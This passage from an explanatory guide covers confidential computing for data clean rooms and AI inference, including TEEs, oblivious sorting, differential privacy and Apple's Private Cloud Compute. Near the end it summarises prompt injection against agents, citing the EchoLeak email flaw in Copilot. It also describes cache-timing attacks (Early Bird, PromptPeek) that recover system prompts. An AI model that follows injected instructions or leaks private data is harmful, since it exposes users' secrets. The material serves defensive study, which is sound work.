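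These prices are based on an old, small model and cloud rates that change often, so the hospital would need to redo the calculation for its own case. If it checks a few patients at a time with a small model, a confidential CPU could be cheaper and would leave NVIDIA out of the trusted computing base. The hospital will probably need the GPU if it sends long records for hundreds of patients at once.

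## How can several parties analyse pooled data without seeing it?

Several parties can analyse pooled data by agreeing on a program and running it in a TEE. Each party releases its decryption keys only after attestation shows that the TEE is running that program. Each receives the agreed result and never sees the others' records. Companies call this arrangement a data clean room.

Banks could use pooled data to detect fraud. A fraudster can move stolen money from an account at one bank to an account at another within minutes, so each bank sees only half of the pattern. A model trained on both banks' transfers could learn the whole pattern. But the banks are competitors, and privacy law limits what they may tell each other about their customers.

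### Two banks train a fraud model

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a clean room with three roles. Data collaborators own the data, a workload author writes the program, and a workload operator runs it in a cloud account. One organisation can fill several roles, but the design is meant to work even if nobody trusts anybody else. Suppose that Bank A and Bank B own the data, a software company writes the training program and a consultancy runs it. Following Google's outline, they could proceed like this:

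1. The banks agree on what the program will do. It will match up transfers between the two banks, train a fraud model on them, and output only the model's weights and an accuracy score.
2. The software company writes the program and packages it as a container. Both banks read the source code and record the container's hash.
3. Each bank encrypts its transfers with its own key and stores them in its own cloud account.
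4. Each bank sets its own conditions for key release. These include the container's hash, the kind of TEE, the attestation service it accepts, and the production version of the operating system, since a debug version would let the operator look inside.
5. The consultancy tests the program on made-up data, then starts the real run in a CVM.
6. The attestation service checks the CVM's measurements and issues a signed token. Each bank's key service compares the token with the bank's conditions and releases the key if they match.
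7. The program decrypts both sets of transfers, trains the model, writes the output to the agreed place and stops.

Neither bank can run the program alone, because the program needs both banks' keys. If Bank A persuaded the consultancy to run a version that also copied out Bank B's transfers, the container's hash would change and Bank B's key service would not release its key. The consultancy has full administrative rights over the cloud account, but it cannot log in remotely to Google's production system, which runs a single container and then shuts down.

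All of this depends on the second step. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* assumes that data owners have audited the container, and its threat model excludes supply-chain attacks on the libraries inside.

### Enforcement by hardware or by contract

Many commercial clean rooms don't use a TEE. The provider loads both banks' tables into its own database, which accepts only approved kinds of query, such as totals covering at least 50 customers. A contract forbids the provider from looking at individual rows. This is easier to set up, works with ordinary database tools, and may be good enough for companies that already trust the provider. But the provider's administrators can read both tables or change the rules, and the banks might never find out. With a TEE, each bank can enforce the rules itself by withholding its key.

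Hardware-based clean rooms may still rely on the provider more than the name suggests. Google Cloud excludes attacks on its own cloud, such as breaking out of a virtual machine, from Confidential Space's threat model. The service depends on Google's hypervisor to load a clean copy of the startup firmware at each restart, and Google supplies the virtual TPM that records the measurements. As documented, the service therefore protects the banks from each other and from the consultancy better than it protects them from Google.

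The banks can reduce this dependence by choosing Intel TDX, which lets them have Intel's attestation service check the CVM instead of Google's. The type of TEE also matters because Google Cloud lists AMD SEV among the supported technologies without specifying SEV-SNP. Older versions of SEV lack SEV-SNP's defences against a hostile hypervisor.

Outsiders have tested parts of the service. NCC Group's *Public Report* covers a Google-funded assessment, in spring 2025, of a version that uses TDX and Intel's attestation service. When NCC Group assessed the private preview earlier, its design review excluded side channels, physical access to the processor and attacks involving the workload author. The last exclusion matters to the banks because their workload author is an outside company.

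Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms follow a similar sequence of approval, attestation and key release. The participants approve a digital contract that specifies the data, the program and the permitted output. Microsoft keeps the contract in a tamper-resistant ledger so that nobody can change the terms unnoticed once they are agreed. The program runs in containers inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

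### VC3 and the traffic between machines

The first research systems tried to protect large analytics jobs, which run on many machines. They used MapReduce, which divides a job into two stages. Machines called mappers each read part of the data and label every record with a key, such as a postcode. Machines called reducers then each collect the records with particular keys and combine them, for instance by counting.

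*VC3* (Schuster, Costa and colleagues, 2015) presented the first system for running MapReduce jobs in the cloud while keeping both code and data secret. The system put the tenant's map and reduce functions into SGX enclaves, along with a small amount of code for exchanging keys and encrypting data. Hadoop, which manages the job, stayed outside the trusted computing base, as did the operating system and the hypervisor. Each enclave also produced a summary of its work. By checking the final summaries, the tenant could tell whether the host had dropped, repeated or altered any data.

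The team tested seven applications on eight workstations. They had no SGX processors, so they emulated the new instructions and added an estimated delay each time a program entered or left an enclave. The basic protection slowed the jobs by less than the normal variation between runs. Extra checks against faulty memory writes added 4.5% on average, and checks on both reads and writes added 8%. Hadoop's delays hid part of the slowdown. When the team ran the mappers alone on one machine, the average slowdowns for the three levels of protection were 4.3%, 15.3% and 24.5%.

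VC3's threat model excluded side channels and traffic analysis. In the same year, Ohrimenko, Costa and colleagues showed in *Observing and Preventing Leakage in MapReduce* (2015) how much a host could learn from traffic alone. They ran three jobs on a sample of 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, grouping the records by age, place of birth and marital status. They assumed that encryption was perfect and that the host saw only how many records each mapper sent to each reducer.

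The host could identify each group by its size, because the rough distribution of ages or birthplaces is public. If the mappers handled one record at a time, the host could then follow each encrypted record into its group in all three jobs and learn the age group, region of birth and marital status of every person in the file. For example, it could tell that the data contained exactly one divorced teenager born in Oceania. The three jobs output only totals, so the host could learn far more from the traffic than from the results.

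Processing the records in large batches did not solve the problem. With ten batches of about 240,000 records, the traffic by place of work suggested that the file was sorted by state of residence, a field that the dataset did not contain. The host could then work out where the residents of California were born.

Ohrimenko and colleagues fixed this by secretly shuffling the records and padding the traffic with dummy records, so the traffic looked much the same for any input of the same size. Their most secure version increased running time by 7% on average.

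### Oblivious sorting and joining

The same problem exists inside a single machine, because the host can observe some of a TEE's memory accesses even when it can't read the contents. For instance, an ordinary decision tree reads only the branches that match a customer's data, so the sequence of reads reveals something about that customer.

Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, addressed this for several organisations that, like the two banks, train a model together. They redesigned neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines, matrix factorisation and k-means clustering as oblivious algorithms, whose sequence of memory accesses doesn't depend on the secret data. An oblivious decision tree can read every branch and keep only the values it needs. Neural networks need fewer changes because they mostly do the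 same arithmetic in the same order for every record. On real SGX processors, the overheads were several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier cryptographic methods.

*Opaque* (Zheng, Dave and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to database queries spread over many machines. In its example, a query counts how many of six patients have each disease; four have diabetes and two have cancer. An ordinary program sends each encrypted row to the group for its disease, so the host sees one group of four and one of two. If the host knows that diabetes is twice as common as cancer, it can tell which group is which and learn the diagnosis of any patient whose row it can identify.

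Opaque avoids this by first sorting the rows with an oblivious sort, which makes the same comparisons in the same order whatever the rows contain. An ordinary sorting program chooses each comparison based on earlier results, so its accesses reveal the order of the data. To sort four rows, an oblivious sort can compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Each time, it reads both rows, puts the smaller one first and writes both back.

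The program also has to encrypt both rows afresh after each comparison, or the host could see whether they had been swapped. AES-XTS memory encryption doesn't do this, so the program needs further protection if the host can read the ciphertext.

After the sort, the two cancer rows come first and the four diabetes rows follow. Opaque goes through the list and writes exactly one output row for each input row:

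dummy, cancer 2, dummy, dummy, dummy, diabetes 4

A dummy is a meaningless encrypted row that the host can't distinguish from a real one. If the list is split between two machines in the middle of the diabetes group, the first machine passes on its partial count. A second oblivious sort collects the two real rows, and the program discards the rest. The host learns that the result has two rows, but not which patient belongs to which group.

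Joining two tables leaks information in a similar way. Suppose the banks want to match each transfer from Bank A with the receiving customer at Bank B. An ordinary join looks up the customer's row for every transfer. If the host sees the program return to one row 5,000 times, it may guess that the row belongs to a large charity or retailer, and it can then see which transfers went to that customer.

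An oblivious join puts both tables into one list and sorts it by account number, with each customer's row just before the transfers to that customer. The program then reads down the list, storing the latest customer's row, and writes either a matched transfer or a dummy for every row. Another oblivious sort moves the dummies to the end. This works when each account number appears only once in the customer table. If both tables contain repeats, the result can be longer than the combined list, and the join needs a more complicated algorithm.

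The extra sorting takes time. Bitonic sort, a common oblivious method, makes this many comparisons for n = 2ᵏ rows:

n × k × (k + 1) / 4

For about a million rows, k is 20 and the result is roughly 110 million comparisons. A good ordinary sort needs about 20 million.

Zheng and colleagues found that Opaque with encryption but no obliviousness ran between 52% faster and 3.3 times slower than Spark SQL, the standard system it was built on. Obliviousness added an overhead of 1.6 to 46 times. An overnight training job would probably still be practical at the low end of that range, but a one-hour query would take nearly two days at the high end. General techniques that hide the memory accesses of any program can slow it even more, by 90 to 450 times in one set of tests on database joins.

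### How much the answer reveals

A TEE controls who can see the input, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the output. In Google's tutorial *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, two fictional banks find the customers they have in common. If one bank uploaded a list with a single name, it would learn from the result whether that person was a customer of the other bank, even though the hardware, the attestation and the program had all worked correctly.

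Totals can be just as revealing. Suppose Bank A knows the fraud status of every customer in a count except Ms Jones, and 411 of them have been flagged. If the clean room reports a total of 412, Bank A learns that she has been flagged too. A trained model can also leak information, because it may respond differently to records it was trained on.

Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to the answer. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of possible outputs S:

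Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. The smaller ε is, the less any one person's data can change the probability of an output. For a count, the program can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero.

With ε = 0.5, the noise typically shifts the count by two or three, so the clean room might report 409 or 414. Any given output is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if Ms Jones is flagged as if she is not. If Bank A initially put the chance that she was flagged at 50%, the answer could raise it to 62% at most.

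Each further answer reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. A privacy budget limits their total. If the banks set a budget of 1, the clean room can answer two such queries and must refuse any more. After two answers, Bank A's estimate could rise to at most 73%. Without a budget, Bank A could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. This would cancel out most of the noise, and Bank A could tell 411 from 412 correctly about 96% of the time.

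When training the fraud model itself, the program can limit how much each customer's data changes the weights and add noise at every step. This usually makes the model less accurate, and accuracy can fall further for rare events such as fraud, where few examples stand out from the noise.

A data owner could submit skewed data to learn about the others. Google Cloud expects programs in Confidential Space to defend against this with differential privacy. This protection has to be in the program's own code, so the banks should check for it when they read the code.

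### Resetting the budget with an old disk

A privacy budget works only if the clean room tracks how much of it has been spent. The program can keep the total in protected memory while it runs, but must save it to the host's disk to preserve it across restarts.

Suppose the host copies the encrypted disk before the first query. The clean room answers two queries and records that the budget is used up. The host then restarts the CVM with the old copy of the disk. The program decrypts it, finds a valid authentication code and reads that none of the budget has been used. A host working with Bank A could restore the disk 49 times to obtain the 100 answers that Bank A needs.

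SEV-SNP and TDX protect a CVM's memory against replay, but not its storage. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-STORE* that CVMs also have no built-in counter that software could use to recognise old data. SGX had one, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counter could wear out within days.

The remedy is a counter that the host can't turn back, kept by someone else. It could work as follows:

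1. The program saves the new budget total to disk together with the next counter value, for example 8.
2. It asks the counter service to move from 7 to 8.
3. It releases the answer only after the service confirms.
4. After a restart, it asks the service for the current value and rejects any saved total with a lower number.

An old disk would carry the number 6 or 7, so the program would refuse to continue. The counter also stops the host from running two copies of the clean room at once, each with its own budget, because the service advances the counter from 7 to 8 only once. The service has to check the program's attestation, or the host could connect a modified program to it. Like a key server, the service should be independent of the cloud provider.

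CVM-STORE includes a counter service of this kind in a storage system for SEV-SNP. To save time, it can group many writes under one counter update, at intervals the developers set between 1 and 281 milliseconds. Sommer and colleagues report that the complete system wrote large objects within about 1% of the drive's unprotected speed and read them within 1% to 19% of it. However, if the machine crashes, the store can return to the last confirmed update, and the privacy budget would then not count any answer released since that update. A clean room should therefore wait for confirmation before releasing each answer, a delay that would hardly matter for a few queries a day.

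Confidential Space has a related gap. Google Cloud acknowledges that the encryption on its writable disk partition doesn't prevent an attacker from restoring old contents, though it considers such attacks highly complex. The partition's key lasts only until the next restart, so the banks would have to store and protect their budget elsewhere anyway.

### Combining TEEs with cryptography

Google applies several of these ideas to data from phones, in a system it calls confidential federated analytics. The system can find, for example, popular new words that a keyboard app doesn't recognise. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key-management service inside a TEE releases the decryption keys only to attested programs on the list and tracks how they use the data. Those programs add differentially private noise before anything leaves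 the TEE.

This design has a single point of failure, since anyone who breaks into the TEE can read each phone's data. Cryptographic aggregation can reduce the damage. Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Each pair of phones agrees on a large random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. The three numbers the phones send look random, but the random parts cancel when the TEE adds the three together, and the total is 2. An intruder in the TEE would see the total before noise is added to it, but not the value from any one phone. The phones have to do more work, and the system needs a way to recover when one drops out halfway.

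The two banks could also do without TEEs. In secure multi-party computation, they split their data into random-looking shares and compute on these together, so each has to trust only that the parties holding the shares won't all collude (some versions need an honest majority). With homomorphic encryption, the banks have to trust whoever holds the decryption key. Neither method relies on a chip maker or on a TEE being free of side channels, but both need far more computation. Schuster and colleagues judged in 2015 that general-purpose jobs would run orders of magnitude slower with such methods, and Zheng and colleagues measured a thousandfold advantage for Opaque over the best earlier oblivious protocols. These comparisons are about ten years old and the cryptography has improved since, so the banks would need current figures for their own job. The cryptographic methods may be fast enough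 for a simple task such as counting shared customers, but TEEs are still much better suited to training a large model. Whichever of these methods they choose, the banks would still need differential privacy to limit what the finished fraud model reveals.

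## How are AI models served to many customers inside protected machines?

A provider can give each customer a separate CVM, run a protected container for each one in a shared cluster, or send everyone's requests through a single protected service. With separate CVMs or containers, the hardware keeps customers apart. A single service is cheaper because customers share the GPUs, but its own software has to keep their data apart.

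Unlike the banks' clean room, which runs one agreed program and stops, a model service may run for months. It also often holds model weights that the company that trained the model wants to keep private.

### Three parties that distrust one another

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a three-way "trust dilemma" among the parties to such a service:

- The model owner, here the software company, fears that the cloud provider's administrators will copy the weights.
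- The data owner, here the hospital, fears that the cloud provider will read its records and that the software company will keep or misuse them.
- The infrastructure operator, here the cloud provider, fears that a customer's program contains malicious code or will try to take over the machine.

A TEE can prevent the cloud provider from accessing the weights and the records. The hospital still has to check what the software company's program does with its data. The TEE does not protect the cloud provider, and it leaves the provider slightly worse off because administrators can no longer inspect a suspicious program. The provider has to rely on the hypervisor, which confines a CVM much as it confines an ordinary virtual machine.

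### Protecting the records and protecting the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats protecting user data and protecting the model as separate problems. If the model is public, only the hospital's prompts and the answers need protection. If the service protects only the weights, the cloud provider can decrypt the prompts at its own gateway before passing them to the TEE, so it can read every one. A hospital told that a model "runs in a TEE" should therefore ask which machine decrypts its prompts.

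Weights are easier to store safely than prompts because they rarely change. The software company can encrypt them once and leave the file in ordinary cloud storage. A loader program in the TEE fetches the file, and a key server releases the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for that key server:

- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient. But someone who took over the software company's cloud administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE at all. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy.
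- **A machine that the software company runs** removes that risk. The company then has to build a secure key server and make sure it checks attestation reports correctly.
- **The TEE itself** can generate the key and never let it out. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no lasting storage, so the key could disappear when the TEE restarts.

The paper cites a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. The report's two highest security levels call for keeping the key in the TEE. Those levels are for models with dangerous capabilities, and the potential attackers include the most capable governments.

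The software company also has to withdraw key access from old versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, obtain the key with a valid attestation report, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

The loader handles both the weights and the prompts, so all three parties have reason to check it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader with no secrets of its own, so that its source can be published. If the build is reproducible, each party can compile the source and get an identical program, rather than trust a copy that another party compiled.

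### Two ways to include an accelerator

Large models usually run on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that is built for the arithmetic these models require. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary.

With native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the CPU passes along data it can't read and its software needs no TEE. NVIDIA's H100 gets its data from a CVM on the CPU, so the hospital has to trust both.

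An accelerator without these features must be linked to a TEE on the CPU. The CPU or hypervisor can allow only the TEE to use the accelerator, for example by reserving particular processor cores. Making the whole virtual machine the TEE and attaching the accelerator to it is simpler, but adds an operating system to the trusted computing base.

The paper warns that a bridge "is not airtight" because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator. Someone who tapped the wiring between them could read the hospital's records. If the hypervisor enforces the bridge, the hospital also has to trust the hypervisor, as with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

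### The path of one prompt

Suppose a doctor asks the model whether a patient's readings suggest sepsis. The service uses a CVM with an H100, and the doctor's device encrypts the prompt all the way to the CVM:

1. The device requests an attestation report, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only the CVM can decrypt it.
2. The provider's load balancer and host software forward the encrypted prompt. They can see its size, timing and network address.
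3. Software in the CVM decrypts the prompt, and the serving program turns it into tokens.
4. The GPU driver in the CVM encrypts the tokens again and places them in the bounce buffer.
5. The GPU decrypts them and runs the model. It keeps intermediate results in its memory as a KV cache, which spares the model from reprocessing text it has already read.
6. The GPU encrypts its output for the CVM. The CVM assembles the answer, encrypts it for the doctor's device and sends it back through the host.

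The plaintext exists on the doctor's device, in the CVM and in the GPU. The CVM's kernel, decryption library, serving program and GPU driver can all read it, as can any monitoring tool in the CVM with enough access.

If the provider's gateway decrypts the prompt instead, the gateway and any machine that handles the decrypted prompt on its way to the TEE can read it too. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's service in 2024, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of users' requests while engineers troubleshoot.

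### Three layouts for many customers

In this table, an administrator inside the CVM is someone with full rights over its operating system.

| | One CVM per customer | One protected container per customer | One service for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates customers | Hardware | Hardware, if each container or pod has its own CVM | The service's software |
| What an administrator inside the CVM could do | Read that customer's data and the model | Read that customer's data and the model, unless the application has further protection | Read the requests of every user the machine is serving |
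| How customers share GPUs | Each CVM has its own | Each pod has its own while it runs; the cluster can reassign them later | Many users' requests run on the same GPUs, often in one batch |

A separate CVM is the easiest layout to understand, but somebody has to administer it. Administrators from the hospital could copy the software company's weights, and administrators from the software company could read the patient records, so when a CVM holds secrets from two parties, the safest arrangement is to let nobody log in.

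Separate CVMs can also waste hardware. Suppose 20 hospitals each need a GPU for 3% of the day. With separate CVMs, they would need 20 GPUs, each idle 97% of the time. A shared service could in principle handle all the work with one GPU running at 60% of capacity, if the requests didn't all arrive at once.

#### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers, the open-source project that gives each Kubernetes pod its own CVM, makes separate CVMs easier to manage. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* bases a reference design on it. Kata Containers wraps each pod in a small virtual machine with a minimal operating system. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the container images itself, in encrypted memory, so the host can't read or alter them. A key broker outside the virtual machine releases the keys for the model. Existing applications can run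 without being rewritten.

The design has the usual limits of a TEE, and it also doesn't protect traffic between pods. If one pod prepares the hospital's records and another runs the model, the applications have to encrypt the connection between the pods.

#### EnclaveX and the cluster administrator

In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) identify another weakness. Kubernetes lets cluster administrators open a command session in a running container, usually to investigate a fault. If this works on a protected pod, the administrator gains full rights inside the CVM, where memory encryption offers no protection.

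NVIDIA, by contrast, states that administrative debugging tools can't expose the contents of a protected pod. The disagreement is probably due to configuration. NVIDIA's design includes policies that control which requests the cluster's software can make to the virtual machine. These policies would keep the administrator out only if they blocked command sessions.

EnclaveX protects the application even if the administrator gets in:

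1. The customer checks the attestation of a configuration service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it a policy that identifies the approved application.
2. When the pod's CVM starts, its measurements cover the operating system and an extra kernel module that EnclaveX adds.
3. The module requests attestation of the GPU. The configuration service checks the reports from the CVM and the GPU, then issues the module a signing key. It also marks the CVM as attested, which prevents a second copy from claiming the same identity.
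4. The module hashes the running application, signs the hash and sends it to the service.
5. If the hash matches the policy, the service releases the decryption keys to that application.

An administrator who enters the CVM would find encrypted files but not the keys, which are in the application's memory. EnclaveX also disables the kernel functions that would let the administrator copy that memory.

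This protection is weaker than the separation between two CVMs because it depends on the CVM's own kernel. An administrator who exploited a kernel bug might still reach the keys. Some research systems for AMD chips avoid this dependence by using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to protect the application from the kernel in hardware. Schambach and colleagues chose a kernel module so their design could also work on Intel and Arm processors, and they extended it to the GPU. They measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary CVM with a confidential GPU, although that setup was 35% to 74% slower per token than an unprotected machine.

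### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. PCC serves all users, so Apple had to keep their data separate on shared machines and prevent its own staff from accessing it.

The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of the iPhone's operating system. The whole server is the protected machine. A separate security processor protects each server's keys. Apple calls this processor the Secure Enclave, but it isn't an enclave in the Intel SGX sense. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its engineers receive only a fixed set of measurements and error records, even during an outage.

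PCC is also stateless, meaning that it is supposed to keep nothing from a request after answering it. The program that runs the model deletes each request after processing it. The system also periodically replaces the memory areas that handled user data, in case any data remained there by mistake. At every restart, the Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the data disk and doesn't save the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

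#### Hiding who sent a request

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few servers. It therefore uses three measures to make it very hard to send a particular person's requests to those servers.

Requests to Apple's servers pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from the servers. The relay can see the address but can't read the request.

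The second lets Apple check that a request comes from a legitimate user without learning which one. It uses RSA blind signatures. In simplified form, the device picks a random token m and a random number r, and asks Apple to sign a disguised version of the token:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod N)

- N and e form Apple's public key, and d is the matching private key.
- "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by N.

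The device removes r from the result, leaving mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The device later sends m and mᵈ with a request. Apple can confirm the signature with its public key, but it never saw m when it signed, so it can't tell which user received that signature.

The third limits how many servers can read a request. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, which the load balancer chooses without knowing who the user is. In a hypothetical system where the load balancer picked 10 of 2,000 servers at random for each request, one compromised server could decrypt at most 0.5% of requests. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could direct more requests to that server, so Apple made it possible to check the load balancer's choices statistically.

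#### Published software and an outside audit

A user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements appear in a public transparency log. Apple promises to publish every production software image so researchers can check that the software they inspect matches what the servers run. It also provides a simulated server for testing and pays rewards for finding flaws. But Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after adding its measurements to the log, so a device could send requests to servers running software that no outsider has examined. Apple publishes only part of the source code, which makes the rest harder to inspect.

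The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited how Apple prepares and certifies the servers. The firm's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report*, signed in February 2026, covers the year to 31 July 2025 and concludes that Apple's controls were effective. Each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and several people have to approve the process.

Ernst & Young's audit supports Apple's claims about preparing servers, but it is narrower than its title might suggest. It did not test whether one user could reach another's data, and it excludes the physical security that three outside data-centre companies provide. Ernst & Young gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and it restricts who may rely on the report.

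The table separates PCC's main guarantees, on Apple's own servers, by what enforces them:

| Guarantee | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The server runs only approved software | Hardware checks at startup, followed by software checks on all code |
| Nobody can extract the server's decryption keys | Hardware |
| Data on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart | Hardware |
| The server deletes each request after answering | Software |
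| Staff can't log in or read requests in logs | Software |
| One user's request stays separate from another's | Software |
| Apple can't link a request to a user | Cryptography, and a relay company that doesn't share addresses with Apple |
| Nobody tampered with the server before installation | Apple's procedures, with an outside observer |

Hardware can prove which software is running, but the guarantees that matter most in a shared service depend on that software being correct.

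#### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, including the most demanding ones, such as complex reasoning. The servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation.

Apple runs its software in CVMs but counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, so they have to meet the same rules on publication and staff access as the software inside. This seems to go against the usual aim of removing the host from that base, but Apple says it doesn't want to rely on TEEs alone against a privileged attacker, particularly one who uses side channels. Google Cloud describes the host software as open source and jointly developed with Apple.

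Apple also added protections against forged or tampered hardware. A public ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the service, which could help a device avoid the diversion attacks on attested TLS. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to forge it. A separate CVM holds the attested keys, away from the software that reads incoming requests.

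MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple's system was not fully implemented when Apple announced it and that the company would add protections during beta testing. Users of the early versions therefore had less protection than the full design offers.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, are also single services that each serve many users. Sardar and colleagues consider Meta's system, among others, vulnerable to relay attacks.

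### Agents that reach outside the TEE

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search engines, calendars and databases. It may also keep a memory of earlier sessions. A TEE protects data only while the data is inside it, but an agent often has to send some of that data out.

The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). An agent arranging a business dinner reads the user's private messages and learns that one guest has a food allergy and is having an affair. The easy way for it to find a restaurant is to send everything it knows about the guests to a more powerful public model. The company behind that model would learn all of it, even though the TEE had worked perfectly. If that company also designed the agent, it could profit from the agent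 sharing too much.

Green's concern may apply less to Apple than he suggests. A reader replied, without giving sources, that Apple's agents cannot access the public internet and instead get general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. The contents page of a revised PCC security guide, recorded by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, offers some support because it lists private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a record on an outside server without revealing which record. However, the guide also covers agents that call tools and keep limited data between requests, so PCC no longer handles only isolated questions. Such agents would still have to share some information with outside services, for example to book a restaurant table.

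An attacker can also exploit an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model then follows as if they came from the user. The risk is greatest when an agent can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages out. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE does not prevent this kind of attack, because the approved program itself sends the data.

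An agent that stores its memory outside the TEE has to encrypt it and detect when the host restores an old copy, as with the clean room's privacy budget. If the agent passes work to other agents, each may run in a different TEE. Attestation can identify the code at every stage, but it can't show that the user agreed to the final action.

Forough and colleagues compared seven research systems that use TEEs to protect models or agents. Two of the systems directly protected tool calls from tampering, one directly protected memory, and none did both. The researchers found no established design that covers a whole agent.

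For now, the hospital could limit what its agent sends. Software inside the TEE could check every tool call, allow connections only to the hospital's own systems and an approved drug database, and remove patients' names from queries. A doctor could approve each message before it leaves the hospital. These checks would make the agent less convenient, and the hospital would have to include them in the software it attests.

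## What can other customers and network observers learn?

Other customers of an AI service can sometimes find out whether someone has recently sent a particular text, and a person watching the network can sometimes guess the topic of an encrypted conversation. Neither has to break the encryption or get inside the TEE. A TEE around a whole service isolates it from the host but doesn't isolate its users from one another. When the shared serving program reuses earlier work to save time, one customer's prompts can change how long another customer waits.

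### The timing of a shared cache

A language model processes the whole prompt before it generates any output. For each token, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In nearly all chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the service can store the numbers from the first prompt in its KV cache and reuse them for the second. The match has to start at the beginning, because a different first token changes the numbers for every token after it.

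Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the time for one token with and without the cache:

t(not cached) ≈ 2N / C

t(cached) ≈ B / W

- N is the number of weights in the model, and C is the number of calculations the GPU can do per second.
- B is the size of the stored keys and values for one token, and W is the speed at which the GPU reads its memory.

For a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, this gives a difference of 0.045 milliseconds without the cache and 0.00035 milliseconds with it. Even the larger difference is hard to detect, but the differences add up over a long prompt.

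Suppose, with invented timings, a service takes 50 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token that isn't in the cache. The hospital asks the model to summarise an unpublished 4,000-token report on a new sepsis drug. A rival drug company that uses the same service has a copy of the report and wants to know whether anyone is studying it.

| What the rival sends | Tokens already cached | Wait for the first word |
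|---|---|---|
| The report, before anyone else has sent it | 0 | 450 ms |
| The report, after the hospital has sent it | 4,000 | 50 ms |
| The first half of the report, then 2,000 tokens of other text | 2,000 | 250 ms |

If the wait is 50 milliseconds, the rival learns that somebody has recently sent the report, but not who. The rival gets only one clean measurement, because its own request caches the report and makes the next request fast too.

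None of the cache studies described below reports a test in confidential mode. Confidential mode is unlikely to stop the leak, because the leak comes from the serving program, which can share a cache in the same way inside a TEE.

### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

An attacker without a copy of the text can try to guess it one token at a time, using the cache to check each guess. PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, does this without relying on small time differences. According to Song, Pang and colleagues, it exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang, the serving program used in the Blackwell tests. SGLang gave priority to requests that matched the most cached text, so an attacker could send several guesses together and see which one it processed first. The attack doesn't work on a service without that rule.

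The Early Bird attack uses response times and doesn't need the scheduling rule. The researchers ran SGLang on their own server with two A100s, which have no confidential mode, and attacked a chatbot over a local network. They tried to recover the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and often wants to keep secret. They trained a second model on a large public collection of system prompts to suggest likely next tokens.

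With one measurement per guess, the attack recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly accepted 10% of the others. With ten measurements per guess, it recognised 99% and wrongly accepted 0.3%. The reported success rate for recovering tokens was 89%, with an average of about 111 queries per recovered token.

An attacker could learn how a prompt begins but would rarely get all of it, so the 89% is not the share of prompts recovered. Out of 200 secret prompts, the 100 best results averaged fewer than 12 tokens each, and the longest had 81. The attack stopped when the second model failed to produce the right token within 80 tries.

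The same study found a leak in semantic caches that would be more worrying for a hospital. A semantic cache stores complete answers and returns one whenever a new question has a similar meaning to an earlier one. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds. The researchers built a test chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and tried to detect whether another user had asked about a named person with a particular illness, such as Alice with heart disease.

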